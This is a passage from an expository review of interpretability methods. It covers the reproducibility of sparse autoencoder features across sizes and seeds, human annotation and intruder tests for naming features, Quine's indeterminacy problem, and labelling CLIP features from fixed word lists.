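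The sparsity penalty causes absorption because one combined feature incurs a smaller penalty than two separate ones, as with the "French contract" feature. Here, though, the general feature also fails to activate in the cases the combined feature covers. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they appeared independently, but absorption occurred when one appeared only together with another. They also found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

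The label "starts with S" fits the feature's strongest examples, but those examples don't show the exceptions. To find the exceptions, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize first letters and looked for words that the classifier got right and the feature missed. *Tree SAE*, a 2026 paper on learning hierarchies of features, still measures absorption with the same first-letter test. The test, like Hindupur and colleagues' F1 scores, works only for concepts that people already know.

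Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs of different sizes converge on one set of basic units. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 features each, on a layer of GPT-2, then added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. If the smaller SAE's reconstruction error falls, the new feature carries information that the SAE lacked. If the error rises, the SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

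Many features did lower the error. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features has one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 has nothing similar. Of the 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE, so the smaller SAE was far from complete.

Larger dictionaries are more complete, but many of their features combine simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first, to break down features rather than activations. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into pieces that a language model labeled as scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only the labels of a feature's pieces, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the pieces accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so they may not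 capture everything the Einstein feature represents.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size gives a complete set of indivisible features, though they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They advise trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task. A statement such as "the network has a feature for Einstein" is therefore incomplete without the dictionary size.

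### How many features may be active

The level of sparsity can also distort features. The main claim of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) is that an SAE with the wrong number of active features learns the wrong features. In the paper's artificial data, when true features tended to occur together, the SAE mixed a small amount of one into the directions of the others. When they tended not to occur together, it mixed in a negative amount.

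Reconstruction error can't determine how many features should be active, because it keeps falling as more become active. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) raised $k$, the number of features a TopK SAE keeps per token, from 32 to 128. The error fell, but the chance that a rare feature active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase also fell, from 64.5% to 49.7%. Dictionary size made little difference. With a larger $k$, more features sit just above the cutoff, where a small change of wording can push them out. Some rare features may respond to the wording itself, though, and those should switch off when it changes.

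### The same data with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Because the order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, they paired each feature with exactly one in the other SAE, using an algorithm that maximizes the average similarity of the pairs. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two features' directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

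Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in another SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Additional runs increased the share of features with a match slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

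Leask and colleagues found close counterparts for 94% of features when they compared SAEs of equal size. Their GPT-2 SAEs used ReLU, and they matched features by decoder direction alone, allowing several features to share a counterpart. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs, so the type of SAE probably accounts for much of the gap between the two studies.

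A good label doesn't guarantee that another run will find the same feature. One feature that turned up in only one run responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label had a detection score of 0.865, so a language model given only the label could usually identify which texts activate the feature. But its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of just 0.10. Paulo and Belrose chose this example for its high score, and shared features score better on average.

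### What recurs when single features do not

When a feature fails to reappear, the second SAE may have missed the structure altogether, or it may have described the same structure with different directions. The second possibility resembles the round cloud of data whose axes can point anywhere. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried to tell the two apart by training 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. The SAEs had 16,384 features each and differed only in their starting values. For each feature $i$ of one SAE, with decoder direction $e_i^{(0)}$, the researchers computed the share of the other 95 that contained a similar direction:

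$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{ \max_j \cos\left(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(s)}\right) \ge 0.7 \right\}.$$

The average share was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its share is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About half of the features were stable and a tenth were unstable. The average is well above Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model with a smaller dictionary and didn't require the encoder directions to match.

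Unstable features mattered less to the network than stable ones did. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the SAE's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Unstable features are active less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. Even then, removing the unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions.

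As a group, however, the unstable features did recur. Their directions were spread over the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable features. The main directions of the region they covered in one run also captured the unstable features of other runs well. Each SAE seems to cover roughly the same region but divide it up differently.

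Gerasimov and colleagues showed with an artificial example that this can happen. They built 100 true features in a 32-dimensional space and placed 20 of them in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane had a reappearance rate of about 0.25. The evidence from GPT-2 is less specific, because the region there takes up more than half of the layer. Gerasimov and colleagues say they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

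The labels of stable and unstable features also differed. Among features whose labels had a detection score above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of labels for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A typical unstable feature had the label "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words", while a typical stable one responded to "so as to" and similar ways of expressing purpose. Given only the labels, GPT-5 correctly sorted 88 of 100 features into the two groups.

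Reappearance is calculated from directions alone, so the researchers' vocabulary can't have produced this difference by affecting which features counted as stable. The difference is some evidence that structure people can describe in terms of grammar or meaning is more robust. A researcher who keeps only stable features will therefore lose many of the features that are harder to describe this way. A language model may sometimes write "substring" because it can't find a better description, and the labels alone don't show how often this happens.

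Other settings changed the balance between stable and unstable features. These are results for the same GPT-2 layer and dictionary size:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variation explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

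ReLU had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations least accurately. Longer training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Dictionary size had no consistent effect. Enlarging the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features cut the unstable share from 22% to 9% in an early layer of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% in a middle layer of Pythia.

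Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Hardly any features were stable, but some feature labels still got high detection scores. A researcher who looked only at the scores might not have noticed a problem.

### Tuning until the features make sense

The correct values for most of these settings aren't known, so researchers try several and keep what works. Human vocabulary can influence the result through their judgment of what works. A researcher whose SAE returns unreadable features will probably suspect a bug or a bad setting, change something and train again. Once the features make sense, the researcher tends to stop looking for faults. Choosing the most readable of several dictionaries has a similar effect to deleting unreadable features from one of them, but it leaves no list of deletions for others to inspect.

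Bricken and colleagues first looked for a measure based on information theory, but gave it up because it didn't generally agree with how interpretable the features seemed or how sparse they were. They then relied on a combination of checks: whether the features seemed interpretable, how often they were active, the reconstruction error, and tests on artificial data. They trained on 8 billion data points partly because more data made the features subjectively "sharper" and more interpretable.

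It is reasonable to judge a dictionary partly by how readable its features are. Researchers have no list of true features to compare with, so they need some other criterion, and reconstruction error alone would favor making as many features active as possible. The purpose is to understand the network, and an unreadable dictionary doesn't help with that. Unreadable features are also sometimes the result of a bug. Stable features tend to have better labels, so readability is a signal of some value.

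But unreadable features can also be correct. A network might use two features together to represent one quantity that people have a word for, and each feature would look odd on its own. Readability is also poor evidence for a conclusion if the researcher has already used it to choose the settings. If someone tries ten settings, keeps the one with the most nameable features, and then reports that most of the network's features have names, that result is partly due to the search over settings.

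Researchers can reduce this problem by fixing the criterion in advance. *PhysSAE* (2026) applies SAEs to networks that solve equations from physics. The researchers put their predictions, thresholds and scoring rules in the analysis code, with a timestamped record, before they trained the networks on which they tested their main claims.

They can also choose settings by criteria that involve no labels. Song and colleagues propose consistency between runs. For two dictionaries with $n$ features each, they find the best one-to-one matching $M$ and average the similarities:

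$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n} \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \frac{|\langle a_i, a'_j \rangle|}{\lVert a_i \rVert \, \lVert a'_j \rVert}.$$

On artificial data, both this score and the similarity to the true features fell when $k$ was too small or too large. The score could therefore help to choose $k$ where reconstruction error can't. On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs scored about 0.80, which is an average similarity, not the share of features that recurred.

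Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs, while the other two seed studies found the opposite. Their ReLU SAEs had many features that were almost never active and matched poorly, which may explain part of the disagreement. In response to the objection that demanding stability could stifle exploration, they accept that a single run is useful for exploring but want measured stability for claims about matters such as safety.

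Consistency should be combined with other measures, such as reconstruction error and how much the network's predictions worsen when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. A method that simply returned a network's neurons would get a perfect consistency score, because the neurons don't change between runs of the method. The criterion also favors common structure: in the tests on Pythia, the average similarity between runs was 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most common ones. Paraphrase tests need no labels either, though someone still has to judge that two texts mean the same thing.

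### A routine for the unlabeled stage

1. Write down the data, the range of sizes and sparsity levels, and the criterion for choosing among them before reading any labels.
2. Train several seeds at each of several sizes. With four runs, a feature's reappearance rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which is enough to spot features that always recur but not to measure small differences.
3. Match the features between runs and report each one's reappearance rate along with how often it is active. *PhysSAE* also computes the similarity between random dictionaries of the same size, which shows how much agreement to expect by chance. An SAE trained on a network with random weights is a further control.
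4. Compare the sizes, and note which features split, merge or disappear.
5. Report the features that recur as the main result. For the rest, check whether the region they cover recurs, and keep them on file with their rates, including those that look unreadable.

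## Naming by human readers

After a method finds features, someone has to say what they stand for. The simplest procedure is to show people inputs that activate a feature and ask what those inputs have in common. Researchers often do this informally with a handful of examples. A few studies have used several readers and written instructions, which makes it easier to see how much the labels depend on the readers.

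### Three annotators and 279 clusters

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, objected that earlier studies of language models had looked only for concepts from traditional linguistics. They instead clustered the activations that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, produced on 250,000 sentences of news text. Clustering 200,000 activations takes about 400 gigabytes of memory, so they left out closed-class words (such as "the" and "of"), words that occurred only once, and words that occurred more than ten times. This left about 210,000 tokens. They divided these into 1,000 clusters using hierarchical clustering with Ward's rule, which favors compact groups.

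Three annotators judged 279 randomly chosen clusters from BERT's last layer. They saw each cluster as a word cloud, along with the sentences that contained its words. They first decided whether the cluster was meaningful and, if so, gave it one or more labels. If the cluster had a sibling in the clustering tree, they also decided whether the two would form a meaningful group. A final step settled disagreements.

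The verdict was "meaningful" for 243 clusters (87%) and "not meaningful" for 36. Of the 187 possible mergers, 142 made sense to the annotators. Dalvi and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the share of judgments that agree and $P_e$ is the share that would agree by chance. Kappa averaged 0.61 for the first question and 0.64 for the second, which researchers conventionally call substantial. The correction for chance makes a big difference here. Raw agreement on the first question was 92%, but two people who said yes at random 87% of the time would agree on about 77% of the clusters anyway.

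Even these figures are probably too favorable, because the study compared each annotator with a final verdict that the annotator had helped to shape, rather than with the other annotators. The figures also cover only the yes-or-no questions, so they don't measure whether three people would have given a cluster the same label.

### New distinctions within old categories

The clusters reflected distinctions that are absent from a standard list of linguistic categories. For example, one cluster held decimal numbers used for percentages, as in "9.6%", and another held decimals used for money, as in "9.6 billion Euros". Under the usual part-of-speech tags, both are "cardinal number". The two clusters were siblings in the tree, so BERT's activations grouped decimals together and, within that group, separated them by use. Other clusters separated land animals from sea animals, and soccer players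 from baseball players.

Dalvi and colleagues also automatically compared all 1,000 clusters with existing categories, counting a match if at least 90% of a cluster's tokens had the same tag. Only 30% of the clusters matched a part-of-speech tag, but about half did after the researchers merged the tags into nine coarse ones.

The 30% measures how often clusters stay within the boundaries of the tags, so the other 70% don't necessarily contain new concepts. A cluster can also match a tag and still reflect a new distinction within it. Both clusters of decimals are in the 30% because they match "cardinal number", although they are among the clearest new distinctions in the study. A cluster of words for food and plants fails to match because it mixes singular and plural nouns, which have different tags.

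### How the readers' categories came back

Dalvi and colleagues define a concept as "a group of words that are meaningful" and rely on people to decide what is meaningful, so a cluster that nobody understands can't be a concept. They call such clusters uninterpretable, but allow that BERT may learn relations between words that people cannot comprehend. The 36 rejected clusters could therefore include noise, groups that required knowledge the annotators lacked, and relations that no person would recognize. Annotators could answer "don't know or can't judge", but the published totals include only the two final verdicts.

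The 87% is also hard to interpret because people are good at finding something in common among a few dozen words. The annotators did not judge randomly assembled groups for comparison, so we do not know how often they find meaning where there is none.

The labels reflect the instructions too. Of the 174 distinct labels, 152 are semantic, 11 lexical (about the form of words), 10 morphological and only one syntactic. The researchers had instructed annotators to focus on semantics first and syntax second. They had also removed the closed-class words, which express many of the grammatical relations in English, and a word cloud doesn't show word order. The automatic comparison found more syntax: 87 of the 1,000 clusters matched a category from a grammar that describes how words combine with their neighbors, and 35 consisted almost entirely of words that begin a sentence.

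The ratio of 152 to 1 exaggerates the imbalance because it counts labels rather than clusters. "First word" is a single label that can apply to many clusters, while each nationality or sport needs its own label. But someone who read only the list of labels would still think that BERT's last layer represents almost nothing but meaning.

The annotators began without a list of labels. After each round, the researchers added the new labels to a shared list and offered it in the next round to speed up the work. The list makes labels more consistent, since otherwise one person may write "soccer" and another "football". But it also makes it easier to choose an existing label that almost fits than to write a new one, and later judgments are no longer independent of earlier ones.

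A label can also affect what researchers conclude about the network. One cluster contained "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" along with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". Dalvi and colleagues labeled it as feminine roles and concluded that BERT associates these jobs with women, even where the sentence doesn't mention anyone's gender. That may be right, but "family and household roles" fits all six words and doesn't suggest a gender bias. Checking the cluster for "actress", which fits only the first label, and "grandfather", which fits only the second, could help decide between them.

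To extend the labels beyond the clusters that people had read, the researchers in this study also trained a classifier on the annotated clusters and used it to label nearly a million tokens in two million further sentences. They offer the result as a benchmark, so other researchers may test their own models against categories based on three people's reading of 279 word clouds.

### Asking which example does not belong

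Readers can judge whether a group is coherent without naming it. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced such a test for topic models, which search documents for groups of words that tend to occur together. People were shown a topic's five most probable words plus an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, and had to find the intruder. Most people would pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but they can only guess when the words have no clear connection, as in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire".

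The score for a topic is the share of people who find the intruder:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{number of people who choose the intruder}}{\text{number of people asked}}.$$

With six words to choose from, random guessing finds the word that doesn't belong one time in six on average. In one topic that included "committee", "legislation", "proposal" and "republican", seven out of eight people chose "taxis", a word the model had assigned to the topic.

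Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. The models that were better at predicting unseen text often had less coherent topics. Similarly, an SAE's reconstruction error doesn't show whether people can interpret its features.

An intruder test requires no labels, but it still depends on what people count as similar. Chang and colleagues told participants to focus on the meanings of words and ignore their spelling and grammatical use. A topic of words beginning with "anti" would probably have done badly under this instruction, however coherent it was. The researchers also removed proper nouns because the task had required too much encyclopedic knowledge in early trials.

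Ghorbani and colleagues gave a similar test to 30 people to evaluate ACE, their method for clustering image segments. Each question showed six images, one of which didn't belong. Participants answered 99% of the questions correctly for ACE's groups and 97% for hand-labeled groups. In a separate task, they correctly told four segments from one group apart from four random segments of the same class of images 96% of the time.

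Participants agreed much less about names. The two most common words for a group together made up only 77% of participants' one-word descriptions of it. People can apparently see that some pictures belong together without agreeing on what to call them.

The near-perfect coherence scores apply only to the groups that passed ACE's filters. For each class, Ghorbani and colleagues formed 25 clusters and kept at most the 40 segments closest to each center. They then dropped clusters that were too small or came from too few images. They report that some of the remaining groups still looked incoherent, perhaps because segments that the network represents similarly can look different to people. None of these incoherent groups was among the five most important for any of the 100 classes studied. This is mild evidence that people can recognize the concepts this network relies on most, though the filters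 may have removed exceptions.

They also found separate groups for wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces, which looked like the same thing. All three had similarly high importance scores, and the researchers don't know whether the network treats them differently. An annotator who labeled all three "ocean" would have hidden this uncertainty from readers.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the intruder test to SAE features of a small language model. Each trial showed four short texts on which a feature was active and one, the intruder, on which it wasn't, with the relevant tokens highlighted. Over 56 features, people found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The participants were the two researchers, so other readers might do worse.

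Paulo and Belrose reject the assumption that an interpretable feature must have a meaning that fits in a few words. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can intuitively tell examples that activate it from examples that don't. This standard is useful because it lets researchers keep a feature that people recognize but can't describe. However, the experiment doesn't show that such features exist, because participants may have thought of a name for the pattern and used it to find the intruder, even though nobody asked them to name it.

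### Quine's rabbit and the shiny tube

A high score on the intruder test also doesn't show which pattern people recognized. If the intruder is an apple, the labels "animals", "mammals" and "domestic animals" all exclude it. The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine described a more general form of this problem in 1960. A linguist studying an unknown language hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit appears, and writes down "rabbit". As *Concept Alignment* (2024) explains, "gavagai" could also refer to a temporal stage of a rabbit or to an undetached rabbit part, and all three meanings fit whatever the linguist observes.

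*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares engineers who try to interpret a network to Quine's linguist, and Räz applies Quine's argument to the naming of neurons. Räz's example of the plane and the shiny tube with horizontal bars is easier to resolve than Quine's, because no picture could show a rabbit without also showing undetached rabbit parts. Planes and shiny tubes usually coincide in photographs of airports, but a picture of a steel pipe with rungs or a wooden biplane would help to decide between them.

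If two descriptions make different predictions about whether the feature is active on some possible input, a researcher has to test such an input to learn which is correct. The choice matters much less to anyone who wants to predict the network if the descriptions agree on every possible input. Most of the mistakes that annotators make probably involve the plane-and-tube kind of ambiguity.

Räz suggests that researchers combine several imperfect methods and trust the concepts the methods agree on. For example, they could look at the images that activate a neuron, generate an artificial image that activates it as strongly as possible, and run TCAV with examples of the suspected concept. The methods fail in different ways, as he points out, but the same person may interpret the images and choose the TCAV examples. Someone who expects planes may then find them with every method. Räz also proposes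 synthetic datasets with labels for intermediate concepts such as body parts and textures. These would avoid some of this bias by letting researchers test their methods on known answers.

*Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) argues, in a different reply to Quine, that people can learn words even with infinitely many candidate meanings if they rank the candidates by plausibility, and that a fairly weak ranking is enough. This works for a child because parents find roughly the same meanings plausible. We can't assume that a neural network's concepts are ones people find plausible, and a reader who ranks descriptions by how natural they seem will try "plane" before "shiny tube with bars", even if the second is more accurate.

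### Matching whole systems of concepts

Roads and Love (2019) argue in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* that a concept can be identified by its relations to other concepts. Suppose that in a collection of texts, "cat" is at distance 1 from "dog" and 5 from "airplane", and "dog" is at distance 4 from "airplane". An image network has three unnamed clusters, A, B and C, with distances of 1 between A and B, 4 between B and C, and 5 between A and C. Only naming A "cat", B "dog" and C "airplane" preserves all the distances, so nobody has to look at a picture to name the clusters. If "cat" and "dog" were equally far from "airplane", and A and B equally far from C, swapping the names of A and B would fit the distances just as well.

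For larger systems, Roads and Love write down the similarity $S_{ij}$ of every pair of concepts in one system and the similarity $T_{ij}$ of every pair in the other. A mapping $\pi$ assigns each concept $i$ to a concept $\pi(i)$ in the other system. Its quality is the rank correlation

$$A(\pi) = \operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\left(S_{ij},\; T_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right),$$

which is high if pairs that are similar in one system are also similar in the other.

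They then tested whether more accurate mappings between text and images also had a higher $A$. The correlation was only 0.16 with 10 concepts, but rose to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. More concepts make naming easier because each has a more distinctive set of relations. This supports Quine's own suggestion that a word's meaning may come from its place in a whole conceptual system.

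The method is better at ruling out large errors than small ones. Swapping two concepts from different groups, such as a pear and a violin, lowered $A$ by 1.31% on average, while swapping two from the same group, such as a pear and an apple, lowered it by 0.16%. Some incorrect mappings scored higher than the correct one.

Roads and Love showed that the information for a correct mapping exists, but left the search for that mapping to later work. With 300 concepts, the number of possible mappings has more than 600 digits. They also made sure that both systems contained the same concepts. Most of their image data recorded which labeled things appear together in a picture, so people had already divided the images' contents into categories. They repeated the analysis with activations from a network trained on unlabeled images and still found fairly good alignment, but the classes again came from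 a list made by people.

In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) used k-means to divide an image model's activations for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, into ten clusters. They then matched the clusters to the ten class names using only the distances between clusters in the image model and between names in a language model. The best pair of image and language models named 51% of the pictures correctly, and the other pairs named between 27% and 45% correctly. Guessing would give 10%.

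This is impressive for a method that never sees a picture together with its name, but the case was easy because the researchers supplied the correct number of clusters and exactly the right ten words. For larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues used the known answers to pick sets of classes that were easy to align. Accuracy was high for many sets of fewer than 40 classes and fell for larger ones. The larger sets required finer distinctions, and the search became much harder. This may be why their results don't show the steady improvement with size that Roads and Love's analysis would suggest.

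The limit may lie in the networks rather than the search. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared each captioned picture's ten nearest neighbors in an image model with its caption's ten nearest neighbors in a language model. The two sets shared 1.35 members on average among 1,024 pairs, but only 0.08 among 15 million. In the larger collection, a car picture's nearest neighbor might show a car in the same pose, while its caption's nearest neighbor might describe the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share broad categories but organize the details within them differently.

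Other researchers are less pessimistic. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) finds that more capable language models still align better with image models if the captions are clean and informative. Even so, this alignment remains well below that between two models of the same kind. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) adds that part of a low score can come from how a language model handles different captions of the same scene, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

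Alignment is a good partial answer to Quine, because relations between concepts narrow down what a feature can stand for. It does little about human-vocabulary bias. Matching features one-to-one with a list of words removes the reader's judgment, but it still gives every feature a word from the list, even when no word exists for that feature. Schnaus and colleagues expect matching to fail for concepts that occur in only one of the two systems, such as "freedom of speech", which appears in text but not in pictures. The same problem would apply to a network's unfamiliar concepts.

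### Rules for an annotation protocol

The following rules don't remove the reader's vocabulary, but they limit its influence and make what remains easier to measure.

1. **Sample before filtering, and include controls.** Draw the features at random, before anyone has removed the unreadable ones. Mix in random groups of inputs and groups with a known concept, and don't tell annotators which are which.
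2. **Test coherence before asking for names.** Fix the number of trials and the pass mark in advance. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), on features of a protein model, requires 50% accuracy where guessing gives 20%, with at least 24 trials per feature. Include weak activations as well as strong ones, since Paulo and Belrose found that people did better on the strongest examples (78%) than overall (65%).
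3. **Accept any kind of similarity.** Tell annotators that spelling, grammar, position and layout count as much as meaning, and show the examples in a form that makes these visible.
4. **Collect labels independently.** Each annotator should write a label before seeing a shared list or anyone else's answer. Hide the network's output as well, as Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) did in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* when they had a language model describe clusters. Merge synonyms afterwards and keep the original wording.
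5. **Ask for a rival description and test both.** In *C²R* (2026), annotators see examples that activate a feature and then judge examples they haven't seen. Some of the new examples should be cases on which the two descriptions disagree, like the steel pipe with rungs.
6. **Separate the reasons for a missing label.** Offer different answers for "I see no pattern", "I see a pattern but have no word for it" and "I don't know enough to judge". Pass features with the last answer to people with other expertise or other languages.
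7. **Measure agreement before any discussion.** Compare annotators with one another, and report agreement on coherence separately from agreement on labels. Publish the number of features that received each answer, and keep those without a label in the dataset.

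## Naming from a fixed list of words or database entries

Researchers can draw up a list of possible labels and have a program pick the one that best fits each feature, rather than asking people what the feature stands for. Network dissection did this for neurons, using a list of things that people had outlined in pictures. More recent studies do it for SAE features, using common English words or the entries of a scientific database. A program applies the same standard to every feature, which three annotators working through 279 word clouds may not do, but it can only return labels that are on the list.

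### The closest of 20,000 words

*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. One network turns a picture into a vector, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training pulled the two vectors together when the text was the picture's caption. Pictures and words therefore share one space, which makes it meaningful to measure how closely a direction found in pictures matches a word.

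Rao and colleagues trained an SAE on CLIP's activations for a large collection of pictures, without using the captions. They then ran the 20,000 most frequent English words through the text network. If $p_c$ is the dictionary direction of feature $c$, $V$ is the word list and $T(v)$ is the vector for word $v$, the feature's label is

$$s_c = \arg\max_{v \in V} \cos\left(p_c, T(v)\right),$$

the word with the highest cosine similarity. Nobody has to look at a picture. The direction $p_c$ is also what the SAE would reconstruct if feature $c$ were the only active one, so the label is roughly the best one-word caption for an image that contains nothing else.

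Many of the labels look right. The pictures that most strongly activated the "asleep" feature showed sleeping animals of various species, and some came from datasets that the SAE had not trained on. But Rao and colleagues chose such examples for their high similarity, so these examples don't show how good a typical label is.

Rao and colleagues tested the labels in a user study, sampling features with high, intermediate and low similarity to their assigned words. Participants looked at the pictures that activated each feature most and judged whether the pictures shared a recognizable concept and, if so, whether the label described it. SAE features did better than CLIP's individual neurons on both questions. Participants also found the pictures less consistent for features with lower similarity, and the features with the lowest similarity did poorly. Rao and colleagues conclude that some features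 don't correspond to any consistent human concept.

The similarity is therefore a useful warning sign, but it isn't independent of what the participants were judging. If a feature represents something people have no word for, it will probably have a low similarity to all 20,000 words, and participants will probably find its pictures inconsistent even if the network uses it consistently. Some other features had consistent pictures but inaccurate labels, and Rao and colleagues suspected that the word list was the cause.

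They tested this suspicion by changing the list. Two features had both received the label "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, each feature received the more specific label. When they instead removed "bridge", the labels became "prague" and "lisbon". These labels are wrong but not random, since Prague has a prominent arch bridge and Lisbon a prominent suspension bridge. Two features that shared the label "tree" were likewise labeled "christmas tree" and "tree in field" with a longer list, and "ornaments" and "branches" with a shorter one.

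The features hadn't changed, but someone who read only the labels might have thought the network had learned about European capitals. The shorter list preserved a distinction that the word "bridge" had hidden. Rao and colleagues don't report how often labels change in these ways, so the examples show only that the problem exists. Rao and colleagues suggest that users can control how specific the labels are by editing the list. This works if the user knows what is missing. They could add "arch bridge" because they had seen the pictures and English has a phrase for what they saw.

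The labels matter because Rao and colleagues use them to explain decisions. They trained simple classifiers on the strengths of the features and listed the features that contributed most to each decision. For a picture of a junkyard, one of these was "toaster", which they attribute to a corroded surface. The feature may stand for toasters, and the surface may resemble one. Or the feature may stand for a kind of worn metal, with "toaster" as the nearest common word, in which case the explanation is misleading even though the classification is correct.

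In another experiment, they trained a classifier to tell landbirds from waterbirds, using pictures in which every landbird was on land and every waterbird was on water. Its accuracy on test pictures of landbirds on water was 71.3%. Keeping only the features related to birds raised accuracy to 86.6%, and removing those features lowered it to 28.5%. If the researchers picked the features by label, the labels were accurate enough to use for choosing features, at least for a subject with plenty of common words.

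### When the best word is a poor one

Suppose an SAE for CLIP has a feature for the rings that wet glasses leave on tables. English has no common word for these. The words on the list most similar to the feature are "coaster" (0.31), "stain" (0.29) and "circle" (0.26).

If every feature gets its closest word, this one is labeled "coaster", although the tables in the pictures had no coasters. An account of the network will then mention coasters, which the network may not represent. If the researcher instead requires a similarity of at least 0.35, the feature gets no label and drops out of the results, so the account will leave out the rings, which the network does represent. The best similarity might rise to 0.50 if someone thought to add "ring left by a wet glass" to the list.

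Moving the cutoff doesn't solve the problem. A cutoff of 0.30 lets the label "coaster" through again. With a cutoff of 0.35, a feature for dogs wearing sweaters might still be labeled "dog" with a similarity of 0.40, even though it is inactive on most dogs. Both of Rao and colleagues' bridge features could pass a cutoff as "bridge", because the word fits both well but doesn't distinguish them.

It is also hard to say how high a similarity should be to count as a match. CLIP tends to place pictures and texts in separate regions of the space, so even a correct word can have a low similarity. A meaningless feature, meanwhile, will always have a closest word, and a longer list makes that match look slightly better. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, the similarity between two random directions is typically about 0.03 above or below zero, but the best match among 20,000 random directions is about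 0.13, and the best among a million is about 0.15. Real words are not spread out at random, so a researcher should compare random directions with the actual list and set the cutoff well above the similarities of their best matches.

Rao and colleagues used both policies. In their main results, they gave every feature a word. They also ran a smaller test on SUNAttributes, a set of scenes with attributes labeled by people. There they used those attributes as the list, dropped features whose best similarity was below a threshold, and merged features with the same label. The overlap with the human labels was 18.3 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 22.0 when they used CLIP to search for the attributes directly. Dropping features was reasonable here because the dataset has no correct answer for a feature outside its list, but for the same reason the score doesn't measure the quality of the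 dropped features.

### The best of a bad lot

Räz's "bad lot" argument against network dissection applies equally well to word lists. Van Fraassen directed the argument against inference to the best explanation, the practice of believing whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence. The best available hypothesis may be false, so anyone who believes it needs a separate reason to think that the truth was among the candidates. When Rao and colleagues removed "bridge" from the list, the right word was no longer a candidate, but the program still returned the best matches among the words that remained.

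Van Fraassen considered and rejected the reply that people are naturally inclined to think of the right hypotheses. A version of this reply is somewhat plausible for CLIP. Because CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, which consist of words, it is reasonable to expect many of its directions to lie near words. That is a reason to trust the list on average, but it doesn't justify trusting any particular label. A direction can also help match pictures with whole phrases without lying close to any single word.

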